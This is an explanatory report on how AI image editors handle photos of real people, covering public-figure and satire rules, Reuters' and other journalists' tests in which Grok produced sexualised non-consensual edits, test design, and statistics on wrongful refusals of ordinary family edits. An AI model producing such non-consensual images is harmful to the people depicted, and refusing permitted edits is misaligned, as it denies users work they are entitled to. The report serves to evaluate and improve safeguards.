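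Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the decision in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang wanted the policies to apply equally to everyone, whatever their "status", and didn't want OpenAI to decide who was "important enough" for special treatment. An opt-out list would let "anyone who can be depicted by our models" decide for themselves. Jang also argued that companies counting the harm a feature might do rarely consider the jokes, lessons and ideas that a ban prevents.

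The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that OpenAI may also have had other reasons for the new rules, since Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images and American politics was turning against content moderation. That may well be right, but it doesn't weaken Jang's argument.

The opt-out itself is harder to defend. Once users can upload photos, a model can depict anyone, not just famous people. A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures, but the form OpenAI described in July 2025 was for public figures. The company mentioned the form in connection with text prompts, so it's unclear whether opting out would have stopped anyone from editing a press photo.

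An opt-out also protects only people who know about it, and they would have to repeat it with every company. About two weeks after the launch, UTS (2025), a university in Sydney, said that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know they could. Because this was so soon after the launch, it is weak evidence of how many eventually opted out.

Performers objected to how OpenAI's video generator, Sora 2, handled their likenesses. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* says Sora 2 let celebrities opt out, a choice that "backfired". But OpenAI said Sora 2 blocked real people unless they had recorded their consent. The problem may have been that this block sometimes failed, in which case the episode is weak evidence about opt-outs.

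An opt-out can also be too strong for politicians. If a head of government could remove their face from the tool by filling in a form, they could block fair caricatures as well as fake images of their arrest. OpenAI's 2025 description mentions no exception for people in power.

### The rule now in force at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, have no separate rule for public figures and no exemption for satire. They ban harassment, defamation and impersonation. They also ban using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which suggests a user needs consent only for a picture that people might mistake for real.

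The July 2025 page was much stricter, requiring explicit consent for any edit to a photo of a real person. Because users could now generate images of public figures, they could, oddly, get a picture of a president by typing the name but could not make even a comic edit to a press photo of the same president without consent.

It is unclear whether the stricter rule still applies. The page is missing from *Terms & policies*, OpenAI's index of its rules. *Images in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, explains how to edit an upload but doesn't mention consent or public figures. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted a single set of usage policies for all its products, so the November 2026 wording is the safer guide. Those policies don't mention the opt-out form either, and it is unclear whether the form still works.

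OpenAI's separate rules for elections, the *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, bar everyone, including ordinary users, from producing campaign messages at scale or creating "deceptive synthetic media". A voter who posts one caricature probably complies with them, but someone who makes fifty versions for different groups of voters does not.

OpenAI's test results suggest that it handles political images very differently from sexual ones. On political prompts written to break the rules, the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 returned a safe image 90.4% of the time, and OpenAI's checks blocked another 9.2%. For sexual content, most of the protection came from blocking.

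The results don't measure how well the system handles satire. An image rated "safe" could be a sharp caricature of the president or a bland picture of a man in a suit, and OpenAI did not publish how often the system spoils or refuses political jokes that its policy allows.

### Three requests under three sets of rules

Suppose a user uploads a news photo of a head of government and asks for a caricature. The user then asks for a realistic photo of the leader being arrested, which never happened, and finally for the same image with a neighbour's face. Neither the leader nor the neighbour has consented to the edits.

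The table compares OpenAI's rules with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and the August 2026 acceptable use policy of SpaceXSI (2026), the current name of the company behind Grok.

| Request | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caricature of a head of government | Probably allowed | No clear answer | Probably allowed |
| Realistic photo of that person's invented arrest | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive, otherwise no clear answer | Probably forbidden |
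| The same edit of a neighbour | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to deceive or harass, otherwise no clear answer | Probably forbidden |

An obvious caricature is unlikely to confuse anyone about whether it is real, so it should pass OpenAI's test. Google's policy is harder to apply. It bans content that facilitates "the insulting of others", and many caricatures are insulting. Google "may make exceptions" for artistic work or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, but users can't know in advance whether it will. SpaceXSI doesn't mention satire. Its ban on depicting people "in a defamatory manner" could cover a cartoon that accuses a politician of taking bribes, but probably not one that only enlarges their ears.

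A fake picture of someone's arrest breaks OpenAI's rule if it could mislead people, even if the user meant it as a joke. Google's bans on impersonation and on misleading claims about government apply only when someone acts "in order to deceive", so a user who labels the picture as satire may be within the rules, even if the label disappears when others share it. SpaceXSI forbids portraying a person "in a false light", a legal term for giving the public a misleading and offensive impression of someone. The policy doesn't require an intention to deceive, so the picture probably breaks it, although SpaceXSI doesn't define the term or explain what difference a label would make.

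None of the three policies distinguishes between a private individual, such as a neighbour, and a head of government, although the harms differ. A fake photo of a president's arrest can reach millions of people and might affect an election, but reporters will probably expose it within hours. A fake photo of a neighbour may reach only one street, but nobody there has the job of checking it.

In EditSafetyBench, an older OpenAI model allowed edits to unsafe political images about twice as often as Google's model did. However, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that Google's Nano Banana Pro made images to support all 30 false claims they tried, some of them about politicians.

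Google offers one remedy to both private individuals and public figures. An adult can complain to Google that another user generated or altered their likeness in the Gemini app without their explicit consent. The person needs a personal Google account and must be somewhere that Google offers selfie verification. They must also have found the picture and worked out that Gemini made it, which is the hard part for most private individuals.

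### Recognising famous faces

Software has to distinguish public figures from private individuals to treat them differently, and a name filter can't do that with an unlabelled photo. Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* reported that in 2025 Gemini refused a written request for a picture of Donald Trump but at first altered his official portrait when a journalist uploaded it. By the next day, Gemini had stopped responding to the original request.

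Google's restrictions on images of famous people seem to depend on the model and the settings. When it relaunched Gemini's image generation in 2024, Google barred all "photorealistic, identifiable individuals", according to Search Engine Journal. Google Cloud's current developer documentation lists a "Celebrity" filter that checks both the request and the finished image for photorealistic celebrities. But Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes a default on some models that allows adults, "including celebrities".

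One way to recognise public figures is to compare the face embedding from each upload with a stored set. Suppose the set holds 5,000 famous people and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unknown person matches at least one celebrity is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

A stricter threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons lowers the chance of wrongly matching a private person's photo to a politician to about 0.5%. That is still about 5,000 errors per million photos of private people, and the stricter threshold would miss more of the real politicians.

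When a service mistakes a private person for a public figure, the effect depends on why it checks for famous faces. If it is stricter with celebrities, a lookalike may be unable to edit their own holiday photo. If it gives users more freedom with politicians, to leave room for satire, someone who looks like a politician loses protection without ever finding out.

In *Critical Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, several users of Flow, Google's video tool, report that a filter for "prominent people" blocked invented characters. One had been using an avatar of themselves and wrote, "who knew I was a prominent person!" In *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, Katje described similar trouble with reference images, and a reply blamed accidental resemblance to famous actors. We can't estimate an error rate from these threads because people rarely post when the software works,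 and the users are guessing about the cause. But lookalikes are a predictable problem for any filter of this kind.

The company would still have to decide whose faces go into the set, and therefore who is "important enough." The set would surely include a president, but perhaps not a mayor, a regional newsreader, or a woman who became famous this week because a stranger filmed her on a train.

Even a correct match doesn't settle whether an edit is acceptable. Xerost, in *Licensed celebrity likeness blocked by "prominent individuals" filter*, described a video service that had a signed licence from an artist. Google's filter rejected the artist's photo before generation began. The filter had apparently recognised the right person but didn't take the licence into account.

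Checking uploads for public figures would also intrude on privacy. To find a few thousand politicians and actors, the service would have to scan every face in every upload, including those of private individuals. It would also have to store the faces of public figures, many of whom never agreed to that. OpenAI's own policies forbid customers to use its services for "facial recognition databases without data subject consent". An opt-out that worked on uploaded photos would have the same problem, because the software would have to recognise a person's face to enforce their refusal.

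### One rule for everybody

A company can avoid having to decide who is a public figure by basing its rule on the edit alone. X's January rule on revealing clothing, for example, applies equally to public figures and private individuals. For sexual edits, a uniform rule blocks very little of value. Satirists have sometimes drawn politicians naked, but they can still do so without an AI photo editor.

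Mockery is harder to regulate. Jang wrote that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests such as "make this person heavier", that these refusals implied being heavy was offensive, and that the company had reconsidered them. Caricaturists have long exaggerated politicians' weight, but a bully can request the same edit to a colleague's photo, and a rule based only on the edit must allow both or neither. If it allows both, the colleague is protected only by the ban on harassment, which the company would struggle to enforce unless the user reveals a motive or somebody complains.

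A uniform ban on realistic images of invented arrests would also stop some satire. OpenAI has tried a compromise for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. Under the October update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), requests for such images produce cartoon-style illustrations instead of photorealistic ones. The aim is to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while still allowing social commentary.

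OpenAI could extend this to invented arrests and other damaging scenes, whoever appears in them. It would not need to recognise any faces. Most political jokes work as drawings, though some would lose their point. A cartoon can still hurt a private person. If someone posted a drawing of their neighbour as a pig in the street's group chat, it would deceive nobody, but the neighbour would have good reason to be upset. OpenAI's bans on harassment and election interference apply to cartoons too, though a drawing that misleads nobody is harder to judge.

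For edits of uploaded photos, applying the same rule to public figures and private individuals still seems better. Satirists who lose some realism can draw, write or use other software. A private person whom a filter mistakes for a celebrity gets no benefit in return, and may not know that the service scanned their face. Face recognition is easier to justify for people who ask for it, as with verified likeness, because they have at least chosen to share their face with the company.

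## Tests by journalists and researchers

Outsiders can check whether a company's software enforces its rules by uploading a photo of a person and asking for an edit that the rules forbid. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* describes how nine reporters did this with Grok in January 2026. Their test is one of the few by the press with a published count of requests and results.

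### Reuters' test of Grok

The reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They made up stories for the chatbot in which the photos showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edit. In some stories, the person was shy about their body or had survived abuse.

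The first round began on the day X announced its rule on revealing clothing, and the second followed about two weeks later. The counts below come from The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The last row shows the true rates reasonably compatible with each result.

| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images returned | 45 | 29 |
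| Share | 82% | 67% |
| 95% range | 70–90% | 53–80% |

The share fell by 14.4 percentage points, but the two ranges overlap a good deal. The uncertainty in the difference is

√(0.818 × 0.182 ÷ 55 + 0.674 × 0.326 ÷ 43) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points

The 95% margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the results are consistent with anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 3. Reuters was right not to call the difference an improvement, because even if nothing about Grok had changed, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance 10 to 16% of the time, depending on the formula.

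Even these ranges are probably too narrow. They treat every prompt as a separate trial, but the reporters used photos of a small group of people, and some prompts were follow-ups to an edit that Grok had just made. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of trials in each group and r measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With 55 prompts and nine reporters, m is about 6. If r were 0.3, which is only a guess, the 55 prompts would carry about as much information as 22 independent ones, and the first range would widen to roughly 61 to 93%. That is still a terrible result for a safeguard.

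### What happened when the reporters gave a warning

In 31 of the 45 successful cases in the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that they would use the picture to degrade the person. These figures count only prompts that produced an image, so they aren't success rates. The published results don't show how many of the ten unsuccessful prompts also included a warning.

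Grok complied with at least 76% of the prompts that included a warning about vulnerability. This minimum assumes that all ten failures included such a warning, in which case Grok complied with 31 of 41. The same calculation gives a minimum of 63% (17 of 27) for prompts that stated a wish to degrade someone. Both true rates could be as high as 100%. It is impossible to tell whether a warning made Grok more cautious, but it did not stop most of the edits.

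Across both rounds, 24 prompts did not produce the sexualised image. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In the others, it returned a generic error, no answer, or a picture of a different, apparently AI-generated person. Some of these results may have come from safeguards that Grok did not mention, and others from ordinary faults, such as busy servers, after which a user could simply try again later.

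xAI answered the findings with the same "Legacy Media Lies" it had sent to reporters earlier in the month. It did not explain what, if anything, had changed between the rounds. In March, however, lawyers for xAI and X wrote that strict limits on showing real people in revealing attire had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. Their letter appears in Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). The second round came a week after that date, and two thirds of its prompts still produced sexualised images. The limits may have been narrower than the reporters' requests, some of which concerned humiliating poses more than clothing, but it is hard to reconcile "stringent" safeguards with that result.

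### Why the rival chatbots refused

The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama identical or nearly identical prompts, and all three declined to produce any images. Reuters did not publish how many prompts each received. If each received all 98, the absence of failures would rule out a failure rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. If each received only 20, the rate could be as high as 14%, which would still be far below Grok's.

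The comparison shows that refusing these requests was technically possible in January, but not that the rivals would refuse a user who didn't mention the lack of consent. The reporters volunteered that the person had not consented, which a man who wants a bikini picture of a colleague has no reason to do, and the ChatGPT refusal they quoted was about consent.

WIRED had already reported in December 2025 that both Gemini and ChatGPT could turn photos of clothed women into bikini pictures when the user made no such admission about consent. The two companies' tools did badly in that test and perfectly in the other a few weeks later, but the results could both be accurate. The companies may have tightened their checks in between, or the statement about consent may have made the difference. The published results aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

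Meta told the reporters that it opposed non-consensual intimate imagery and that its tools would not comply with requests for it. OpenAI said that it had safeguards and was closely monitoring how people used its tools. Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not reply.

### The checks after X's announcement

On 14 January, the day X announced its new rule, Musk asked in a post reproduced by TechSpot whether anyone could break Grok's image moderation. Journalists in several countries had test results within about a day.

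X said it was blocking such edits by location in Britain, and Grok answered some requests there with "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." But reporters at The Verge, using free accounts, could still undress real women in photos and put them in sexualised poses. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make swimwear pictures of real people on the morning of 15 January.

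The Guardian also checked on 16 January what happened after the edit. It used photos of fully clothed real women to make short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and it could post such a clip on X, where anyone with an account could see it within seconds. A test of the finished file alone would not have shown that X allowed the post. The Amsterdam judgment quotes the article.

Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that free users could still alter pictures through the edit button on X on the afternoon of 15 January, although X had said that only paying subscribers could edit images with Grok. The button sent people from X to Grok's separate website, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The subscriber limit did not apply there. A tester who started from a picture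 on X could therefore test a different product without noticing.

Most of these checks were demonstrations, with no count of attempts. One example is enough to disprove a company's claim that its software no longer does something, but it can't show whether the new limits stopped 10% of such edits or 95%. Some readers of the January headlines may have concluded that X had changed nothing, which was untrue of the public @Grok account.

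### A single test in a Dutch lawsuit

Examples of Grok's output also decided an argument in court. Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X in February. On 9 March the companies' lawyers wrote that they had been unable to verify the group's claim that Grok still made sexualized images of real people. They asked for the account used, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. Two days later Offlimits sent examples, including screenshots of a video made on 9 March from a photo of a real man, showing him undressing.

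Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes a courtroom demonstration on 9 March, but the hearing was on 12 March and the judgment relies on the screenshots. The companies did not dispute that Grok had made the video without checking whether the man had consented.

The defendants' lawyers argued that their clients could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. They said no one could technically guarantee 100% compliance, which is true, and any fair test should allow for it. But on 6 March, five days before Offlimits sent its examples, the same lawyers had "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok permitted such images. The court found it inconsistent to argue both that Grok could not make child abuse images and that full compliance was impossible, and it granted the injunction. It also asked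 why the safeguards seemed to cover Grok on X and the website but not the separate app.

The companies' request for details was reasonable, whatever their motive, because engineers can't fix a failure without knowing which product produced it and what the user asked for. But publishing those details would give other people a request that works, so it is better for testers to send the details to the company or a regulator and publish only the counts. Several news reports about Grok printed requests word for word.

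### Later tests

WIRED compared several chatbots again in June 2026, after finding sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. International Business Times UK reported that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked the requests. Gemini refused one but made a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. Google declined to comment. The requests involved celebrities, whom a model may be able to draw without an upload, so the results are weak evidence of how the chatbots handle photos of private people.

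In 2026, security researchers also kept finding failures in leading tools, including those from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) and Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the January test with the same photos and requests. The closest test from the second half of the year is the Guardian's test of head coverings, published on 1 October according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026). In it, ChatGPT and Grok declined to remove a woman's dress, which is encouraging for Grok compared with January. However, the woman was AI-generated, and refusing to remove a dress doesn't show how the software would respond to a request for swimwear. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before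 the state sued in November.

### How to read a test result

Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* describes a test by a reporter at The Verge, who uploaded photos of himself. Grok undressed him for free in the app, on X and on the website. If Grok was stricter with photos of women, its overall failure rate in a test would depend on the proportion of men and women in the photos. For example, suppose a tool makes 90% of the harmful edits requested for men and 50% of those requested for women. Its failure rate would be 77% if two thirds of the photos showed men, but 63% if two thirds showed women.

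Six of the nine Reuters reporters were men and three were women, and the published results aren't broken down by sex. Most targets of undressing edits are women, so a single rate from a mostly male team may overstate or understate the risk to women.

Testers can avoid the ethical problem and keep the test realistic by using their own face, or a colleague's with permission. A generated face also harms nobody, but the software may treat it differently. In January, Grok's rules were looser for imaginary adults than for real ones, so a bad result with a generated portrait might only show that the software had correctly identified it as synthetic. Some journalists made images of Musk in a bikini. This seems less troubling because he had shared such a picture of himself, but a test with a famous face is a poor guide to how the software treats private people.

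The tests also differed in what they counted. The Reuters team counted sexualised images, while EditSafetyBench, the November benchmark of commercial editors, counted whether a system returned any image. An editor that responds to a request for a bikini by returning the woman in her original coat would pass the Reuters test but fail EditSafetyBench. Counting polite refusals would be an even worse measure, because most of Grok's unsuccessful replies to the reporters did not include one.

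The number of attempts matters because the same request can get different answers. When Axios tried to reproduce one group's findings on Grok, it got repeated refusals. If a tool makes a harmful edit 5% of the time, a tester who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 59 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

The names "Grok" and "ChatGPT" can each refer to several products. Anyone can see the pictures @Grok posts in public threads, so researchers can count them, as AI Forensics did. Pictures made in the Grok tab on X or in Grok's separate app or website stay private unless the user shares a link. Outsiders can learn about those only by running tests or from people who come across the results.

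The versions that companies sell to developers also need separate tests, because their checks and filter settings can differ from those in the consumer apps. A bad score for one version doesn't prove that the other would fail.

### Why outsiders can't test with images of children

Every test described here used images of adults. In most countries, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime regardless of the reason, and a tester who gets an AI tool to generate one has made it. American law makes no exception for safety work, and OpenAI has complained about this. The result may be illegal even if the tester starts from an ordinary school portrait or a generated picture of a child.

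The most serious harm, sexualised images of minors, has the least outside evidence. Researchers can report images that other people have made. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexualised material from Grok's image tool that seemed to show minors, and it passed the examples to French regulators and Point de Contact, a French organisation with official status for reporting illegal content. Such finds prove that failures happened, but outsiders can't calculate a failure rate because they don't know how many attempts the software blocked.

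The company may not know either. When the Canadian commissioner asked for an estimate of harmful or non-consensual deepfakes of minors and adults, xAI said it had no reliable way to provide a breakdown for the separate app and website. X could say only that it had removed 126 posts after Canadian users reported them.

Testers can lawfully run some related tests. With parents' permission, they could upload ordinary photos of children, ask for a new background, and see whether the service applies its rules for minors. This would show whether the software detects that a photo shows a child, but not how it would respond to a request for a sexual edit.

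In November 2025, the UK government announced an arrangement that would let approved AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse images without breaking the law. Developers could then find failures and retrain the model before release. Reporters and independent researchers without approval would face the same restrictions as before, so the public would depend on approved testers to publish their findings.

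### Designing a better test

A good test of adult edits could build on the strengths of the Reuters reporters' test, which used real people who had agreed to take part, plain requests, and the same prompts for every company. It would need to be larger in every respect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%, a tester needs about 140 independent prompts in each round, while the reporters used 55 and 43.

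Twenty adults with seven harmful requests each would give 140 pairs of photos and requests, but these would not be fully independent, as explained above. Recruiting more people helps more than adding requests. Using the same pairs in every round also helps, because the tester can compare each pair's results across rounds.

The group of volunteers should include more women than men, and a range of ages and skin tones. Each volunteer should know in advance what kinds of pictures the software might make of them and when the testers will delete the files. Volunteers should be able to withdraw halfway through, because someone who agreed to a bikini picture for research may feel differently once it exists.

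Each harmful request should come in two versions, with and without a statement that the person objects. The difference in responses would show how much a chatbot's caution depends on users admitting the objection, which the January comparison could not show. The list should also include harmless edits of the same photos, because otherwise an editor that refuses everything would get the best score.

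The testers should finalise the list before they begin and run it separately on the app, the website and the developer service, in more than one country if the company blocks edits by location. For each attempt, they should record the same five details that the companies' lawyers requested from Offlimits. Two people who don't know which product made each picture can then sort the results into harmful images, harmless images, stated refusals, errors, and pictures of somebody else. If they often disagree, the definition of "sexualised" probably needs revising.

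These tests don't require tricks. Most of the people who misused @Grok at the turn of the year asked bluntly, so testing blunt requests measures the protection that matters to the largest number of people. Attempts to defeat the safeguards belong in separate work, and testers should send the details privately to the company.

Full nudity is harder to test because such images could fall under American laws on intimate imagery. The reporters did not request it, so their figures don't cover the most damaging edits. A company can reduce that problem by inviting auditors. In June xAI refused the Canadian commissioner's recommendation to suspend its image tool but agreed to provide quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that its safeguards work, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. Auditors with access to the company's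 records could count blocked requests as well as finished pictures, which no reporter with an ordinary account can do.

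## Refusals of ordinary personal and family edits

Blocked requests produce no images for outsiders to count, so much of the public evidence on wrongful refusals comes from user complaints. One complaint, *Firefly refuses my picture even though it does comply with the rules* (Pierre34290849e836, 2026), concerns an old photo of a child on a bench with their mother, both clothed. The mother had since died, and the child, now an adult, wanted to animate it with Firefly, Adobe's AI image and video generator. According to the complaint, Firefly rejected the photo for breaking the rules.

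A forum member who signed as Nate replied that Adobe won't generate anything that resembles a child. The user had searched Adobe's guidelines for such a rule and found none. Adobe's current guidelines (2026) list nude minors and minors shown "in a sexual manner" as examples of forbidden content, and neither example covers a child sitting on a bench.

Another forum expert had described a narrower rule in January. In *Gallery depicts babies and children* (swest@wboc, 2026), a business customer couldn't generate a picture of a baby in a car safety seat. The expert answered that still images of children should work and that Adobe prohibits only videos of them. If that is right, Firefly was following Adobe's rule when it refused to animate the bench photo. The refusal would not count as over-refusal, although the user still didn't get the video.

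When OpenAI launched its image editor in March 2025, it banned edits to photos of children, which had a similar effect. A woman of 90 could not have used the editor to repair a scratched portrait of herself at six, because the rule depended on how old she looked in the picture.

### Tracing a refusal to its cause

Companies seldom explain individual refusals, so people usually have to guess the cause. In *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed*, sswitze1 (2025) complained that Firefly blocked requests to smooth wrinkled shirts and straighten a necklace in family portraits. Google's Nano Banana made the same edits. Nate again blamed children in the photo, but sswitze1 didn't mention any. A nudity check is at least as likely a cause, because shirts and necklaces lie next to bare skin.

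Age checks are the obvious possible cause when a tool refuses to edit someone's picture of their own child. In *Safety protocols prevent the use of children*, Michael_Epstein could not make videos with pictures of his grandchildren, and a reply on Google's developer forum pointed to the child-safety filters. But Google doesn't block every edit of a child. In *Content policy clarification*, a parent used a Gemini model to turn photos of their own children into superhero illustrations. All 24 independent attempts succeeded, so the true refusal rate for such edits is probably below 12% (95% confidence). The rate could be higher for realistic edits than for comic-book ones.

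Photoshop users have complained for years about blocked edits near bare skin. Adobe acknowledged part of the problem in November 2023, when it said an update should reduce errors "on or near skin-tone areas". In January 2025, one user wrote that a bathing suit anywhere in the photo was a constant problem and that Photoshop often refused to remove people from clients' holiday pictures.

*Generative AI Restrictions on Portraits in Lightroom/Photoshop iPad* (LB Photography xoxo, 2026) describes a portrait of a model draped in a sheet with only her shoulders bare. Adobe's tools refused to lengthen her hair or add a vase of flowers to the background. Adding a vase is harmless, so the photo itself probably triggered the block. Adobe's community manager replied that users cannot adjust the filter.

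A patient with a surgical scar could face the same problem. Early nudity detectors used a simple ratio, as *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) explains:

skin share = skin pixels ÷ all pixels

A close-up of a mastectomy scar might be 80% skin, while a distant nude figure on a wide beach might fill only 5% of the picture. A filter that blocks images with more than 40% skin would block the medical photo and allow the nude. Newer detectors are trained networks that can use shapes and surroundings as well as colour, but they may still flag a bare chest after surgery because the medical purpose may not be visible.

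**Trigger words.** An innocent instruction can contain a word that a filter associates with harm. In *gpt image 1 not working*, kevinruss (2026) reported an error in an Adobe product, and a reply listed words associated with children, such as "boy", among the common causes. A parent would naturally use that word to describe their own son.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's editor always blocked one harmful instruction but often allowed another, even though OpenAI's moderation tool had given the two identical risk scores. They suspect that a single word, such as "inappropriate", explains the difference. A parent who asks an editor to hide something inappropriate in a family photo might set off the same filter.

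**Blanket caution about real people.** In *Image generation keeps failing with ‘Content blocked’*, Terry_Mingle asked why Gemini wouldn't vary the pose in a modest fashion photo, and a forum reply said that Google treats images of real people as sensitive. This can't be a complete ban, since Google advertises edits of people and the parent's 24 attempts all worked. The software may block edits at a lower level of risk when a photo shows a real person.

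### What extra refusals cost in OpenAI's 2025 tests

The best figures on over-refusal are historical and come from OpenAI's March 2025 tests, which added refusals by the chat model to the automatic blocks.

In human testers' conversations, this extra layer raised the share of safe outcomes from 0.955 to 0.971 but reduced the share of allowed requests served from 0.941 to 0.856. The table converts these scores and those from two other tests into errors per 1,000 requests without and with the layer. It assumes OpenAI calculated the safety score on forbidden requests and the other score on allowed ones.

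| Test | Unsafe outcomes per 1,000 forbidden requests | Wrongful refusals per 1,000 allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers' conversations | 45 → 29 | 59 → 144 |
| Synthetic conversations | 31 → 25 | 101 → 170 |
| Prompts resembling real use | 71 → 68 | 4 → 7 |

In the first test, the extra layer prevented 16 unsafe outcomes but caused 85 more wrongful refusals. In the last test, it prevented three unsafe outcomes and caused three more wrongful refusals, and the system still served 99.3% of allowed requests.

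The gap between 0.856 and 0.993 comes largely from the choice of prompts. People trying to break a safeguard ask for things near the limit of what it allows, so even their permitted requests look suspicious. The more realistic prompts presumably included many that nobody would mistake for abuse. They also included no uploaded photos. Some of the synthetic conversations included them, but OpenAI didn't publish separate results for those conversations.

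The system wrongly refused requests more often when they were close to the limit on sexual content. With both layers in place, it refused about 12% of the allowed requests in the human testers' erotic-content set and 14% in the synthetic one. Editing a photo that shows a swimsuit or a surgery scar is more like those requests than like changing the background of a school portrait.

Equal numbers of forbidden and allowed requests also make the trade look better than it would be in practice. Suppose that one request in 100 is forbidden and the rates for realistic prompts apply. Among 100,000 requests, the chat model's refusals would make this difference:

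1,000 × 0.003 = 3 fewer unsafe outcomes

99,000 × 0.003 = 297 more wrongful refusals

That is 99 wrongful refusals for each unsafe outcome prevented. This could still be justified if the unsafe outcome is a fake nude of a colleague and the refusals mostly stop people from making birthday cards, but not if many of the unsafe outcomes are mildly gory cartoons.

*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound harmful, found a similar trade-off across five text-to-image models. Safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. The web version of DALL·E 3 responded safely to 82.5% of harmful prompts but refused 51.7% of the harmless ones in a smaller version of the test. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused almost no prompts of either kind. A more accurate check can reduce both unsafe responses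 and unnecessary refusals, but the trade-off is a good reason to ask for both rates.

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 gives no comparable over-refusal rate. In Yang and colleagues' tests, older image editors blocked 0.7% to 3.6% of benign edits to ordinary photos, and a much higher share of benign edits involving sensitive themes.

Even a low rate affects many people. In September 2026, OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week. If the company wrongly refused one request for every 100 images it made, that would come to

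3,000,000,000 × 0.01 = 30 million wrongful refusals a week

or about 50 every second. At November's figure of 4 billion images, it would be 40 million. Many of those images have nothing to do with photos of people. If only a tenth did, the September total for such photos would still be 3 million a week.

### Who is refused more often

Adults who look young have the strongest grounds to complain about these refusals, since OpenAI's 2025 classifier labelled roughly one adult in five as a child. Young women are probably affected more than young men, because age estimates tend to be less accurate for female faces. When NIST ran frames from a single phone video through age-estimation software, the estimated ages varied by a few years from frame to frame, so a 21-year-old woman could have one holiday photo accepted and the next refused.

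These gaps may be shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms have smaller average errors and smaller differences between groups, but photo editors don't necessarily use those algorithms.

Nudity filters also seem more likely to flag photos of women. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* cites research that found more false alarms on women's bodies than on men's. There is much less evidence on body type. A filter that relies on the share of visible skin might flag a large woman in a swimsuit more often than a thin one because she fills more of the frame, but that is a guess.

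The direction of skin-tone bias is uncertain. Skin detectors can be sensitive to colour and lighting, and one built around light skin might wrongly block photos of light-skinned people more often while missing nudity on darker skin. In 2023, one Photoshop user noticed refusals mostly near colours similar to a white person's skin, but this is an anecdote, and Adobe has since changed the software.

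A low refusal rate can also mean less protection. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found some evidence that Meta's image generator was less likely to refuse sexualised depictions of Black girls than of White or Asian girls. A fair comparison of refusal rates between groups has to count harmful requests separately from harmless ones.

Whether an editor refuses can depend on the wording of the request as well as the face. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image editors to make each of 1,002 AI-generated faces look like a member of each of eight groups, which combined four racial or ethnic labels with "gay" or "straight". OpenAI's model still refused 1,896 of the 8,016 requests after five tries, while Google's refused five. OpenAI's model refused more often when the request said "gay" than when it said "straight", and more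 often for Asian and Hispanic than for Black or White.

Refusing to redraw someone as a stereotype may be the right response, so these refusal rates don't measure over-refusal. But if the word "gay" itself raises the chance of a refusal, a couple who use it when editing their wedding photo could be refused more often than other couples. The study didn't include such requests, and both models date from 2025.

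Datta and colleagues also found that OpenAI's model sometimes refused and sometimes carried out the same request. A user who is refused may therefore learn nothing about the rule, or learn only to keep trying.

### Giving reasons and hearing appeals

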